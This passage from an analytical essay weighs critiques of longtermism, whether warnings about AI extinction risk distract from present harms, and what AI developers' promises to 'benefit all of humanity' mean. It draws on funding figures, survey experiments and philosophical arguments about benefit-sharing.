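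If 'humankind as a whole' refers to the survival of the species, the sentence is a fairly plain historical claim, since humankind outlived all these disasters. It doesn't follow that they were minor for the tens of millions of people who died, and Bostrom doesn't say it does. But the metaphor makes it easy to infer the second claim from the first.

Longtermists have also complained about missing context in other quotations. In a later paper, Bostrom calls the breakdown of global civilisation "a giant massacre for man, a small misstep for mankind", if humanity recovers. In the next sentence, he says that perhaps we should simply regard both this and extinction as unimaginably bad. He also writes that the first four priorities should all be to reduce existential risk, but there he is describing what follows for standard utilitarians, and not his own position, since he isn't one.

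In the other passage, from his 2013 doctoral thesis, Nick Beckstead writes that rich countries have more innovation and more productive workers, so saving lives there may do more for the future. He therefore found it more plausible that "saving a life in a rich country is substantially more important" than saving one in a poor country, other things being equal. Torres links this argument to white supremacy, and Crary cites it as an example of a racist strain in longtermist thinking.

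Crary reports that Beckstead has since added a note to the thesis. In it he denies that lives in rich countries are intrinsically more valuable, and says that putting worse-off countries first is generally best for public health. She objects that he hasn't disavowed the reasoning.

Beckstead's claim applies only "other things being equal", and they seldom are. If bednets save a life for $4,000 and a hospital in a rich country needs $1 million to save one, saving the second life would have to do 250 times as much for the future to be as good a use of money. But the costs can be equal, for example when patients in two countries need the same spare dose of a medicine. Beckstead's reasoning then favours the richer patient. It gives the two patients' welfare equal weight, but chooses between them by how useful they are to others. Anyone who counts indirect effects faces this problem, and it is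 most serious for strong longtermists.

On the Effective Altruism Forum, Haydn Belfield's *Response to Torres’ ‘The Case Against Longtermism’* accepts many of Torres's criticisms of Bostrom, but denies that they apply to longtermism in general. A longtermist doesn't have to be a utilitarian, want people to settle space, think that simulated minds matter or favour the rich. Longtermists might pay scientists in a rich country, but the work is meant to benefit future generations, just as malaria vaccine research is not meant to benefit the scientists who do it. Belfield adds that future people have no vote and can do nothing to us, while we can impose burdens on them. He therefore finds it ironic to accuse people who speak up for them of defending an unjust hierarchy.

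This is a good answer to the claim that longtermists *must* neglect the poor. They might still do so in practice, but critics conflate at least three claims about this: that donors have moved money away from the global poor, that the public has stopped paying attention to harms AI already causes, and that governments have neglected those harms. Evidence for one of these claims may not support the others, since a foundation could, for example, cut its malaria grants without any voter noticing.

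### Have donors moved money away from the global poor?

If longtermism has diverted money from poverty, the shift should be visible among donors who support both causes. Coefficient Giving, a foundation called Open Philanthropy until 2025, funds longtermist work. It has also historically been the largest single donor to programmes recommended by GiveWell, which looks for the most cost-effective ways to save and improve lives, mostly in poor countries. The table combines figures from *GiveWell fundraising up 17% in 2024, driven overwhelmingly by returning donors* and GiveWell's *Metrics Report 2025* (2026).

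| Year | Total GiveWell raised | From donors other than Coefficient Giving |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $355 million | $255 million |
| 2024 | $415 million | $307 million |
| 2025 | $616 million | $516 million |

Coefficient Giving's own commitment stayed at $100 million a year. In December 2025 it promised $175 million for 2026, then later raised this to $1 billion. It calls the increase a "one-off surge" and explains that it expects much more philanthropic money for this kind of work in future. It also funds global health outside GiveWell. According to its *Cool Things Our Global Health & Wellbeing Grantees Accomplished in 2025* (2026), it approved over $400 million in grants that year to help people and farm animals.

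Donations to the global poor through GiveWell rose quickly in the same years that AI risk became a mainstream concern, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that longtermism has reduced existing budgets. But donations might have risen even faster without longtermism. Some donors may also have given more because governments cut foreign aid sharply in 2025, an emergency to which GiveWell responded with 25 grants worth $53 million.

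GiveWell had not expected Coefficient Giving's support to continue after 2025. GiveWell reports that the foundation renewed it partly because of a new estimate of how cost-effective GiveWell's recommendations are, and partly because Good Ventures, the foundation's main funder, had more money and wanted to spend it faster. Neither reason has much to do with how important AI is. They also suggest that the foundation's budget isn't fixed from year to year, so an extra dollar for AI safety need not mean a dollar less for malaria.

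The answer also depends on what donors to AI safety would otherwise have done with their money. Suppose ten people each give $1 million to AI safety. If three of them would otherwise have spent it on bednets, and the other seven would have kept it or given it to their old universities, the global poor lose $3 million rather than $10 million. If the same movement persuades other people to give $4 million to bednets, the poor gain $1 million overall. A foundation's accounts don't show what donors would otherwise have done or how much the movement led other people to give.

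GiveWell directed $427 million in 2025 and expects the programmes it funded to save about 86,000 lives. That is about $5,000 per life, even including money that went to programmes with other aims. At that rate, moving $100 million a year from GiveWell to AI safety would mean about 20,000 fewer lives saved each year. The true figure would probably be lower, because the last $100 million does less good than the average. GiveWell says in *Scaling Our Impact, With Support From a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026) that it has lowered its minimum standard from eight times its benchmark to six, since it expects to have more money to spend.

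*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* reports that the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, received over $600 million for work on existential risk from AI, more than GiveWell directed in all of 2025. If that money had gone to GiveWell's programmes and worked as well as the average grant, it might have saved 120,000 lives. But it was taken from the poor only if the donors would otherwise have given it to them.

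These figures would not reassure Crary, who thinks that effective altruists' work on poverty is also harmful. In her view, it treats the symptoms of an unjust economy and draws resources away from movements that could change that economy. She therefore rejects Peter Singer's proposal that effective altruists return to helping people escape poverty. Singer thinks such work is as likely as almost anything else to improve the future. Crary's complaint about accountability also applies to Coefficient Giving, which raised its support for GiveWell's grants from $175 million to $1 billion without giving the people who depend on those grants a say.

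### The pause letter and its critics

The dispute about attention became prominent in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it. Some of the strongest criticism came from researchers who also wanted to restrain AI companies. Some of them had written 'Stochastic Parrots', a well-known 2021 paper about the dangers of large language models. The critics thought the letter focused too much on speculative risks and disregarded harms that the industry was already causing.

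*Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) describes how people came to see this as a fight between two camps, 'Ethics' and 'Alignment'. Researchers in the Ethics camp complain that existential risk attracts money, students and influential government posts, while some of those who raised concerns about biased algorithms suffered professionally for it. Some in the Alignment camp deny that resources are imbalanced in this way. They also complain that their opponents dismiss catastrophic risks without good arguments, and say that if AI might kill everyone, working only on algorithmic bias may be like rearranging deck chairs on the Titanic.

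Bristow and colleagues attribute much of the dispute to a disagreement about probability. Alignment researchers generally expect that people will eventually be able to build AI systems that nobody can control, while Ethics researchers think this very unlikely in the foreseeable future. Anyone who calls concern about such systems a 'distraction' is assuming that they are unlikely. We wouldn't say a fire crew was distracted if it left a burning shed to save a burning hospital, but we might if the hospital was not on fire.

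The camps also differ in their values, much as utilitarians and prioritarians do. Alignment researchers mostly try to protect the greatest number of people, including future generations, whereas Ethics researchers give priority to those who already carry most of society's burdens. Someone could therefore accept a high estimate of the risk and still object to how researchers divide their time. But both camps want strong regulation, often support the same proposals, and think technology companies usually fail to take ethics seriously. Bristow and colleagues stress that many people's views don't fit either camp.

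In June 2023, shortly after the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction, an editorial in *Nature* told readers to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday". The philosopher Huw Price thinks this was reckless. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (Price 2023) defends the principle that the worse a possible failure would be, the less likely it must be before we can safely ignore it. Commercial aviation has roughly one serious accident for every ten million flights. Price suggests we should accept no more risk than this from a technology that threatens the whole species, and notes that experts' estimates of the risk from AI are far higher.

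Price's principle gives us good reason not to ignore the risk, but we can't use it to decide how to divide a limited budget between that risk and harms that are certain. He recognises that time and money are finite, and recommends that the same community work on both, because decisions about today's technology can limit what people can do about later versions.

### Do headlines about extinction make people care less about present harms?

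Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the claim about public attention with three online survey experiments in 2024. They recruited 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans for the first experiment, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons for the second, and 4,800 Americans for the third. The samples were balanced for gender and political ideology.

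Hoes and Gilardi divided the participants in each study into four groups. One read five headlines, with short introductory texts, about AI as an existential threat. Another read about immediate risks, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. To keep the style consistent, they had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*. Participants then rated whether AI could cause various harms, how likely these were within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

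If talk of extinction distracts people, those who read about it should rate immediate harms, such as bias, misinformation and job losses, lower than the control group does. The table shows the differences and their P-values, which are adjusted because the researchers tested many hypotheses. A P-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect, and researchers usually treat a value below 0.05 as significant.

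| Rating of immediate harms | Study | Scale | Effect of existential headlines | Adjusted P-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Capability | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | 2 | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | 2 | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

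Six of the seven differences are in the opposite direction to the one critics fear, though only one of these six is significant. The exception is the perceived impact of immediate harms in the second study, which fell by 0.42 points and narrowly missed significance. This would have been some evidence of distraction, but the drop didn't recur in the larger third study. The headlines did raise ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm, by 0.28 points on the five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. Even so, people in every group of the third study thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so.

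Hoes and Gilardi found no consistent evidence of distraction. Their study is too limited to show that the distraction claim "simply is not true", as the blog post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* says it does. The participants read five headlines once, which is very different from months of news coverage. They could also raise their rating of one danger without lowering another, whereas a journalist with one story to write or a minister with one bill to introduce has to choose. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) observes that the result counts against a simple theory about individuals but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

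Warnings about extinction may not be a very effective way to get the public's attention. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that such warnings have failed to engage the public for long, partly because people avoid thinking about death and can't easily relate the danger to their own lives. Drawing on a test of messages on 1,063 people, they report that concern about AI rises more when people hear about threats to their jobs, relationships or mental health. If they are right, campaigners who fear extinction have a practical reason to talk more about present harms.

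### Does talk of extinction help AI companies?

The Carnegie Council article is less concerned with what the public thinks than with how companies and politicians behave. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reconstruct this kind of argument from articles and interviews. One of them, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter. In their version, talk of existential risk has four effects:

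- It increases hype and investment in AI.
- Technology executives dominate policy debates while calling for self-regulation.
- Companies steer public discussion towards future risks.
- Politicians concentrate on laws for AI that doesn't exist yet.

The argument's other premise is that if talk of existential risk has these effects, it distracts from harms AI causes today. Swoboda and colleagues ask whether each effect happens, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it would distract anyone.

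Investment in generative AI rose to $25.2 billion in 2023, nearly eight times the 2022 figure. Swoboda and colleagues think the release of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation, since it could have caused both the investment and the worry about humanity's future. Executives are prominent in AI policy debates, as they are in many industries, but companies have usually gained by playing down risks, as tobacco and energy firms did. AI companies also respond to present harms that damage their reputations. In 2024, for example, Google stopped Gemini from generating images of people after it produced historically inaccurate ones.

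Swoboda and colleagues conclude that the argument that concern for humanity's future distracts from present harms is largely unsupported, although they accept that it could cause some distraction. For instance, people who worry most about bias might want developers to spend their time cleaning up training data, while people who worry most about extinction might think this achieves little.

Their reply works better against the claim that talk of extinction *makes* companies powerful than against Kaspersen and Wallach, who need only say that powerful companies can use such talk. A company can play down the harm its product does today and emphasise a danger years away. Swoboda and colleagues answer that this would be risky, because frightened voters and politicians may demand stricter rules now. That seems plausible, but it is a prediction about how the strategy would turn out, so it can't show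 that no company has tried it.

### Have lawmakers neglected present harms?

President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI is a useful test because it followed several months of public alarm about extinction. It dealt with dangers from the most powerful systems, but also with bias, disinformation, fraud and job losses. President Trump revoked the whole order in January 2025.

In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill aimed largely at catastrophic risks from the biggest AI models, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. According to Swoboda and colleagues, he worried that it would burden the state's AI companies and argued that smaller, specialised models might prove just as disruptive. He also signed several bills on deepfakes and other fake content. If fear of extinction had crowded out present harms, we would expect the opposite result. The veto also counts against the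 idea that rules about distant risks are always convenient for industry, since Newsom worried that these would burden it.

These cases show that lawmakers can deal with both kinds of harm, but they don't show what would have happened if extinction had never come up. Perhaps the staff who spent months on SB 1047 would have written a stronger law on biased hiring software. International meetings are better evidence for the critics. The British government's summit in November 2023 concentrated on existential risk. Swoboda and colleagues reply that a global meeting naturally takes up global dangers, just as climate summits discuss warming rather than local air pollution. Soon after the summit, a House of Lords committee warned that exaggerated fears for human existence must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems.

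American and British laws also do little for many of the people critics have in mind. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* argues that neither the fear of extinction nor the usual list of immediate harms captures what AI may do to the global South. Disinformation campaigns caused trouble in Kenya before large language models arrived, and the article predicts that such campaigns will have much more serious effects in poorer countries. A legislature could therefore give equal time to deepfakes and extinction and still ignore the people most exposed to harm.

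### Can present harms make extinction more likely?

Some researchers deny that we must choose between addressing present and future harms, because present harms can make an existential catastrophe more likely. In *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022) borrow Ord's idea of an existential risk factor, which is something that makes an existential catastrophe more likely or leaves us less able to respond to one, even though it may not destroy humanity's potential by itself. The standard example is a war between great powers, which might lead the countries involved to build or use worse weapons.

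Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen argue that AI systems far less capable than people can have similar effects by changing who holds power and how reliable information is. If governments believe they are in an AI arms race, they may cooperate less and take fewer safety precautions. AI surveillance gives states more knowledge of their citizens and more power over them, which could help a dictatorship last. Large technology companies can also resist regulation. When Australia proposed in 2021 to make platforms pay for news, Facebook restricted Australian news on its site and Google threatened to withdraw its search engine from the country.

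Even a small effect of this kind would matter: if surveillance and disinformation raised the risk of extinction this century from 10% to 10.1%, they would cause an expected 8 million deaths, counting only people alive today. But the paper proposes possible causal links without estimating their strength. The effect could be much smaller, or AI might reduce other risks by more.

If the links are real, people who fear extinction and people who fear surveillance have good reason to work together. Crary would probably still object, because this argument bases concern for the victims of present harms on how their suffering affects the future. Beckstead's comparison of rich and poor countries has the same structure. A longtermist persuaded by Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen would have a strong reason to fight mass surveillance, but no similar reason to help a family denied a loan by a biased algorithm,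 unless such refusals also made a catastrophe more likely.

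## Who is meant when AI developers promise to benefit all of humanity?

Several AI companies have promised to benefit humanity, and OpenAI has promised to benefit all of humanity. If a biased algorithm denies a family a loan, whether such a company has broken its promise to them depends on what it promised.

### What the companies have written

OpenAI states in its charter that its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) "benefits all of humanity". It defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. It also promises to use any influence it gains over AGI "for the benefit of all", and states that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". A fiduciary duty is the kind of duty that trustees owe to the people whose money they manage.

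Ebrahim (2026) reports that in its tax forms for 2022, OpenAI described its aim as AI that "safely benefits humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". Willison (2026) points out in *The evolution of OpenAI’s mission statement* that the 2024 version changed "humanity" to "all of humanity" and dropped the mentions of safety and of being unconstrained by a need for financial return.

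The literal wording of OpenAI's mission supports the most demanding of the four readings of 'benefits humanity', that every person gains. A technology that left out half the world wouldn't benefit all of humanity. But on this reading, AGI would break the promise if it left even one person worse off without compensation. Probably no major technology has ever met that standard, so OpenAI may mean something weaker.

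OpenAI's chief executive has offered several weaker versions of the promise to benefit all of humanity. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) writes that OpenAI wants a future where "everyone can have an excellent life", which covers each person but guarantees only the opportunity. He also writes that "society as a whole will benefit", which could be true if total welfare rises. And he expects that "most people could live more meaningful lives than most are able to today", which covers only a majority, and not necessarily the same majority as today. This would still be true if the people who do well now lost everything and a larger group took their place.

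Other developers promise less. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* says the company's certificate of incorporation defines its purpose as developing advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity". This can be read collectively, so that a rise in the total benefit or the longer survival of humankind would fulfil it. It legally permits the board to weigh effects on other people alongside stockholders' interests, but does not require it to. Google DeepMind hopes that its technologies could "improve billions of people's lives", which counts the people who gain but not anyone who loses.

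| Statement | Closest reading | What would break it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: "benefits all of humanity" | Every person gains | One person left worse off |
| Altman: "most people" could live more meaningful lives | More people gain than lose | Most people no better off |
| Altman: "society as a whole will benefit" | Total welfare rises | A fall in the total |
| Anthropic: "long-term benefit of humanity" | Total rises, or humankind survives longer | Careless development that makes the long-run future worse |
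| Google DeepMind: "improve billions of people's lives" | Many people gain | Fewer than two billion people gaining |

None of these promises has a date. Belsunces Gonçalves (2025) argues in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* that promises about an undefined future are nearly impossible to check in the present, which helps them keep attracting investment. Developers can always tell someone who loses a job to AI this year that the benefits are still coming.

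The promise would also be harder to keep with AGI as OpenAI defines it, meaning systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. Most people now get their share of economic growth through wages. Such systems may leave many of them unable to earn much from their work, and the benefit would then have to reach them some other way.

The charter does contain one promise that outsiders could test. If a safety-conscious project with compatible values comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI promises to stop competing with it and start helping it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here’s what’s changing*, found no mention of stepping aside in the 2026 principles, although the charter, including this clause, was still on OpenAI's website in August 2026. Altman now expects periods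 when OpenAI will need to work with governments and other developers to solve serious safety problems before going further, but he doesn't say what would trigger one.

### Does humanity have interests to serve?

Soon after the release of ChatGPT, the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh called the promise "empty" unless we can first give a careful account of what 'humanity' means, at a time when inequality is growing and our survival may be in danger (*ChatGPT, Large Language Technologies, and the Bumpy Road of Benefiting Humanity*, 2023). Human values conflict, and developers have to choose between them. For example, a chatbot may not be able to be both as helpful and as harmless as possible. Kasirzadeh asks whose values settle such cases, and what makes it legitimate to prefer them.

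"Empty" seems too strong, because "every person gains" and "total welfare rises" both have clear meanings even without a theory of what humanity is. The problem is that OpenAI hasn't chosen between them. But Kasirzadeh is right that somebody makes these choices on everyone's behalf, and a company can't settle whose values should take priority by announcing that it works for humanity.

*Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural* argues that there is no single set of human interests for an AI to serve, based partly on a theorem by the economist Kenneth Arrow. The problem is easiest to see with voting. Suppose a third of people prefer fast AI development to slow, and slow to a ban. Another third prefer slow to a ban, and a ban to fast. The rest prefer a ban to fast, and fast to slow. Two-thirds of people then prefer fast to slow, two-thirds prefer slow to a ban, and two-thirds prefer a ban to fast,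 so whichever option is chosen, a majority would prefer a different one.

Arrow proved that the problem extends beyond majority voting. With three or more options, any rule that turns everyone's rankings into one consistent ranking must violate at least one of a few reasonable conditions, such as that no single person dictates the result. The paper concludes that no definition of society's best interest can be at once coherent, fair and non-dictatorial.

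Humanity's interest can be defined despite Arrow's theorem, which covers only rules that use the order in which people rank the options. If we also know how much each person would gain or lose, we can add up those amounts and get a consistent ranking, as Harsanyi did. This requires comparing different people's welfare and deciding whether the badly off should get extra weight. There are several ways to do this, and they favour different people, so a developer who picks one is making a moral choice for everybody else.

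The paper also concedes that people share at least one aim, that humanity should persist. It treats this as a limit on what may happen, since that aim doesn't help anyone decide who should bear the burdens of avoiding extinction. A developer could still say that "benefiting humanity" means, at a minimum, not ending it, which is a real commitment but far less than an excellent life for everyone.

### Who writes about the future, and who does the work?

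Barkett (2026), in *The Compulsory Imaginary*, studies how two chief executives write about humanity. The texts are Altman's *The Intelligence Age*, of about 1,000 words, and *Machines of Loving Grace* by Dario Amodei of Anthropic, about ten times as long. Both came out in the autumn of 2024. The method is critical discourse analysis, a close reading that looks at what a text includes, what it leaves out and what position its author writes from. Barkett finds four moves in both essays:

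- **Disowning prophecy, then prophesying.** Amodei is put off by AI leaders who talk like prophets, but goes on to predict a doubled human lifespan and cures for most diseases.
- **Making AGI seem inevitable.** Altman runs through the Stone, Agricultural and Industrial Ages and arrives at an "Intelligence Age", as if recent investment decisions were simply the next stage of history.
- **Admitting a risk and moving on.** Altman grants that the story won't be entirely positive, and in the same sentence says that the upside is tremendous.
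- **Making the company indispensable without mentioning it.** Neither executive discusses competitors, revenue or investors, and "we" slides between humanity and the firm.

People in poor countries feature prominently in these essays as beneficiaries of AI. Amodei suggests that AI could raise income per person in sub-Saharan Africa to China's present level within a decade. But Barkett observes that people in poor countries have no part in deciding what AGI should be or which risks are acceptable.

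Barkett's analysis is one scholar's reading of two essays in the same genre, published about a month apart, and it includes no evidence about how readers respond. Barkett thinks the similarities come partly from the position the two companies share, but accepts that imitation and market pressure may also explain them. The analysis also does not show that the predictions are false. A woman cured of malaria by an AI-designed drug has benefited whether or not anyone asked her opinion. But she might have preferred more clinics, or slower, safer technology, and she had no way to say so.

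The journalist Karen Hao looks at people who are already part of the AI industry but share little of its wealth. Science News' *Does the AI industry operate like a modern colonial empire?* quotes her asking, "a better future for whom?" In an interview with The Intercept (2026) about her book *Empire of AI* (2025), Hao draws four parallels between AI companies and colonial empires. They take resources that aren't theirs, including writers' work and private photographs. They pay very little for a great deal of labour. They control information, since most AI researchers work for them or depend on their money. And they present themselves as the good empire, which must win to stop an evil one from bringing disaster to humanity.

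According to IE University's *How AI Companies Became Empires*, Hao met workers in Kenya who earned a few dollars an hour sifting through toxic content so that ChatGPT's users wouldn't have to see it. Low pay doesn't by itself break a promise that every person will gain. Someone who freely takes the job may be better off than without it, and her complaint is then that her share is too small. But lasting psychological harm from the content can leave her worse off than if the industry had never existed. Polluted air can do the same to people who breathe it. Hao cites the 35 methane gas turbines that power Elon Musk's Colossus supercomputer in Memphis, in a community with a long history of bad air.

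One of the book's figures for local harm was a thousand times too high. It compared the water that a proposed Google data centre in Cerrillos, Chile, might use with what the town's residents used. Hao (2025) explains in a correction that a government document had given cubic metres as litres. The original figure implied that each of the town's 88,000 or so residents used less than a glass of water a day. With the correct units, the centre could use about 5.33 billion litres a year, 4.5% more than the residents' 5.10 billion. This is the most that Google could draw under its proposal, and actual use might be lower. Even so, a town short of water has good reason to object to a proposal that could roughly double demand.

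In *Resisting Dehumanization in the Age of ‘AI’*, the linguist Emily Bender (2024) questions the word 'human' itself. She draws on the scholar Alexander Weheliye, who describes blackness as a changing system of unequal power that determines which humans can claim full human status. People have often spoken of 'mankind' while denying some of its members that status. For Bender, dehumanization includes failing to see another person as fully human, treating them accordingly, and being seen or treated that way. One of her examples is crowdwork, where platforms replace workers' names with IDs and encourage clients to treat workers like interchangeable pieces of software.

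This shows that a promise to benefit everyone isn't proof of concern for everyone, though it doesn't show that anyone at OpenAI means to leave people out. Bender also proposes a stricter test, which counts an AI system as accurate only if it is accurate for everybody. Suppose a speech recogniser correctly transcribes 99% of what 90 people say but only 60% of what ten others say. It averages about 95% across all 100 people but fails Bender's test.

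### A net gain in jobs

A net figure can hide the people who lose. If companies in one country laid off 200,000 people because of AI, while building data centres created 300,000 construction jobs, the net effect of AI would be a gain of 100,000 jobs.

But the people who get the new jobs need not be the ones who lost the old ones. A graphic designer who loses her job is unlikely to be wiring a data centre a month later, and she may not live near one. More people could gain than lose, but clearly not everyone gains. The total effect could be positive or negative. Losses exceed gains if each layoff harms the worker more than 1.5 times as much as each building job benefits the person who gets it.

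With real data, even the subtraction would be doubtful. A count of layoffs over several years would include many workers who had since found other jobs, while a construction figure might show only how many extra jobs existed at one time. Companies may blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway, or not disclose its role in cuts it did cause. A count of layoffs also leaves out people who were never hired. Better data would improve the net figure, but the designer still couldn't learn anything about her own prospects from it.

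### Can people use the promise against the companies?

Defenders of universal language can reply that it gives excluded people something to appeal to. American abolitionists quoted "all men are created equal" against slaveholders, although some of the men who signed the Declaration of Independence owned slaves. If OpenAI had promised to benefit only its customers and shareholders, the Kenyan annotator and the graphic designer could call it selfish, but they couldn't accuse it of breaking a promise.

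Some people already use the mission this way. The OpenAI Nonprofit Commission (2025), which advised the company after consulting community institutions, reported real enthusiasm for the mission. It also reported understandable questions about how OpenAI could carry it out in a world where "all" too often ends up meaning "some", a criticism that depends on the company having said "all".

Blaszczyk (2025) is less hopeful in *Confronting Empty Humanism in AI Policy*, because anyone can use such language to serve their own interests. In the consultation on America's AI Action Plan, OpenAI called for "democratic AI" and a permissive reading of copyright law, while film industry lobbyists invoked human creativity to ask for a stricter one. Courts say human authors are at the centre of copyright, but publishers and other intermediaries usually get the money. Blaszczyk thinks this kind of reassurance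 can protect existing arrangements by making reform seem unnecessary.

Both sides could be right, since much depends on whether anyone can enforce the promise. OpenAI's *Our structure* says that the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, controls the company and can replace its directors at any time. As a public benefit corporation, the company must advance its stated mission and consider everyone it affects. But when this structure began in October 2025, all but one of the Foundation's directors also sat on the company's board, and only one more was due to leave that board within a year. The people who can hold the company to its promise are therefore mostly the people who run it. An annotator in Nairobi can quote the charter in a newspaper but has no vote on either board.

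### Five arguments that everyone is owed a share

Kasirzadeh has since helped to make the promise more specific. She and Iason Gabriel, who works at Google DeepMind, think everyone is owed a share of the benefits, regardless of what any company has promised. They offer five arguments for this and admit that each has limits.

| Argument | Why people have a claim | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Human rights | They need technology to get the food, health care and schooling that are theirs by right | The claim ends once those needs are met |
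| Squandered potential | Developers could do enormous good at little cost | The cost may not be little |
| Circumstances of birth | Where people are born largely decides how their lives go | Unfairness may not oblige anyone to correct it |
| Tree of knowledge | Developers build on what other people know and do | Some people contribute nothing |
| Global economic institutions | Everyone lives under the unjust rules of one world economy | Rich states may have to act first |

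The 1948 Universal Declaration of Human Rights includes a right to share in the benefits of scientific progress, which Latin American delegates championed. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh grant that AI isn't yet necessary for meeting most people's basic rights. It could become necessary, and if AI makes much better medicine and schooling possible, the minimum that people can demand may rise. States have the first duty to provide this minimum. When they fail, the duty can pass to whoever is best able to help, which may mean AI companies.

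**Squandered potential.** The consequentialist case for sharing won't persuade everyone, partly because consequentialism permits objectionable trade-offs between people, so Gabriel and Kasirzadeh turn to a milder principle that if we can do something extraordinarily good while sacrificing little, we should. Building advanced AI is extremely expensive, but they answer that we should measure the expense against the size of the benefit. This makes the principle much less mild, because almost any sacrifice looks small beside a large enough total benefit, and people who object to aggregation will also object to that.

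A child in sub-Saharan Africa is fifteen times as likely to die before the age of five as one in a rich country, and no child chooses where to be born. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh defend technology, rather than money, as a remedy for this unfairness. They argue that access to technologies such as electricity has shaped whole countries' prospects, and that rich countries aren't transferring enough money anyway.

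On the **tree of knowledge** argument, AI developers owe everyone a share of the benefits because they rely on centuries of mathematics, and also on miners, teachers, taxpayers and everyone whose writing ends up in training data. Nozick held that we don't owe anything for benefits we merely receive. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh respond that developers don't receive this knowledge passively but use it on an industrial scale to make money. It is harder to see what a small child or the inhabitants of a remote island have contributed. The answer is that nobody can trace every contribution, so the best practical course is to share with everyone. That is sensible policy, but it doesn't show that the child has earned anything. The argument is strongest for people like Hao's annotators, whose work we can trace, which is a reason to give them more than an equal share.

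World trade depends on rules that people can't opt out of and that often protect industries in rich countries at the expense of poor countries. Everyone who takes part in this system shares some responsibility for improving it. AI companies have profited from the system and gained unusual power to improve it.

Together, these arguments support a distributive promise much better than any mission statement does. They rule out keeping the benefits for a few, but allow inventors to receive more than other people. They don't settle how much anyone is owed beyond "something significant". Gabriel and Kasirzadeh also separate the claim to benefit from any right to a say in governing the technology. A claim to *some* benefit is also weaker than a claim to be better off overall. The graphic designer might get a material benefit from AI, such as free medical advice from a chatbot, and still have lost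 far more than she gained.

### A share of the windfall

*The Windfall Clause* (2020), by Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, proposes that AI companies commit in advance to giving away part of their profits if those profits ever become enormous relative to the world economy. The timing matters because a company gives up little by signing when it sees only a tiny chance of such success, but has a great deal to lose once it is already succeeding. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh mention a related idea, a Windfall Trust for all living people, which would direct a percentage of the returns from advanced AI towards globally beneficial ends.

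As an invented example, suppose a company agreed to give away a fifth of any yearly profit above $100 billion, and one year it made $1 trillion. It would owe $180 billion, or $22.50 for each of 8 billion people. If the money went only to the tenth of the world's population who live on less than about $3 a day, each of them would get $225, which is at least a fifth of their yearly income. So a windfall payment could help the very poor a lot but would make little difference to almost anyone else.

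OpenAI once had a rule with a similar purpose. When it created a for-profit company in 2019, it capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment, with anything beyond that going to the nonprofit. The 2025 restructuring replaced this with ordinary shares, which have no cap on returns. OpenAI reports that the Foundation received 26% of the company, worth about $130 billion at the time. Microsoft held roughly 27%, and employees and other investors the remaining 47%. The Foundation will get more shares if the price rises more than tenfold after 15 years.

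The Foundation's stake was worth about $16 for each person alive. If OpenAI became ten times as valuable and the Foundation kept its 26%, the stake would be worth about $160 per person, and the other shareholders would own $3.7 trillion. Under a cap on investors' returns, the public's share would instead grow as success became more extreme, which is the situation the Windfall Clause was meant for. The new arrangement may well produce more money for charity if OpenAI is only moderately successful.

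Other proposals rely on governments. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh note that the United Nations Secretary-General, António Guterres, has called for a global fund for AI. Altman writes that governments "may need to consider new economic models" so that everyone can share in the value AI creates. This moves much of the responsibility for benefiting 'all of humanity' from the company that made the promise to governments. Some of the governments with the largest numbers of poor citizens have no AI companies to tax.

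Equal payments also wouldn't make 'every person gains' true. If the graphic designer earned $60,000 a year and can't find similar work, a yearly cheque for $22.50 leaves her $59,977.50 short. To keep the literal promise, someone would have to identify everyone who loses and compensate each of them for their losses. None of the companies' statements includes a plan for that.

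## Whose good is left out of 'human flourishing'?

Suppose someone did compensate the graphic designer in full, paying her $60,000 a year for life even though nobody ever needed her work again. Whether AI has left her worse off depends on what makes a life go well, and so does any claim that AI will help humanity "flourish".

### A comfortable country that no longer governs itself

In a hypothetical country, AI systems run the government and the economy. Everyone is healthy, well fed and well entertained. The systems reply politely to complaints, but no vote can change what they do, and after two generations hardly anyone minds. Theories of well-being disagree about whether these people are flourishing.

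According to hedonism, a life goes well if it contains a lot of pleasure and little pain. If people in this country are happier than their grandparents were, their lives are better. Losing the vote is bad for them only if it makes them unhappy.

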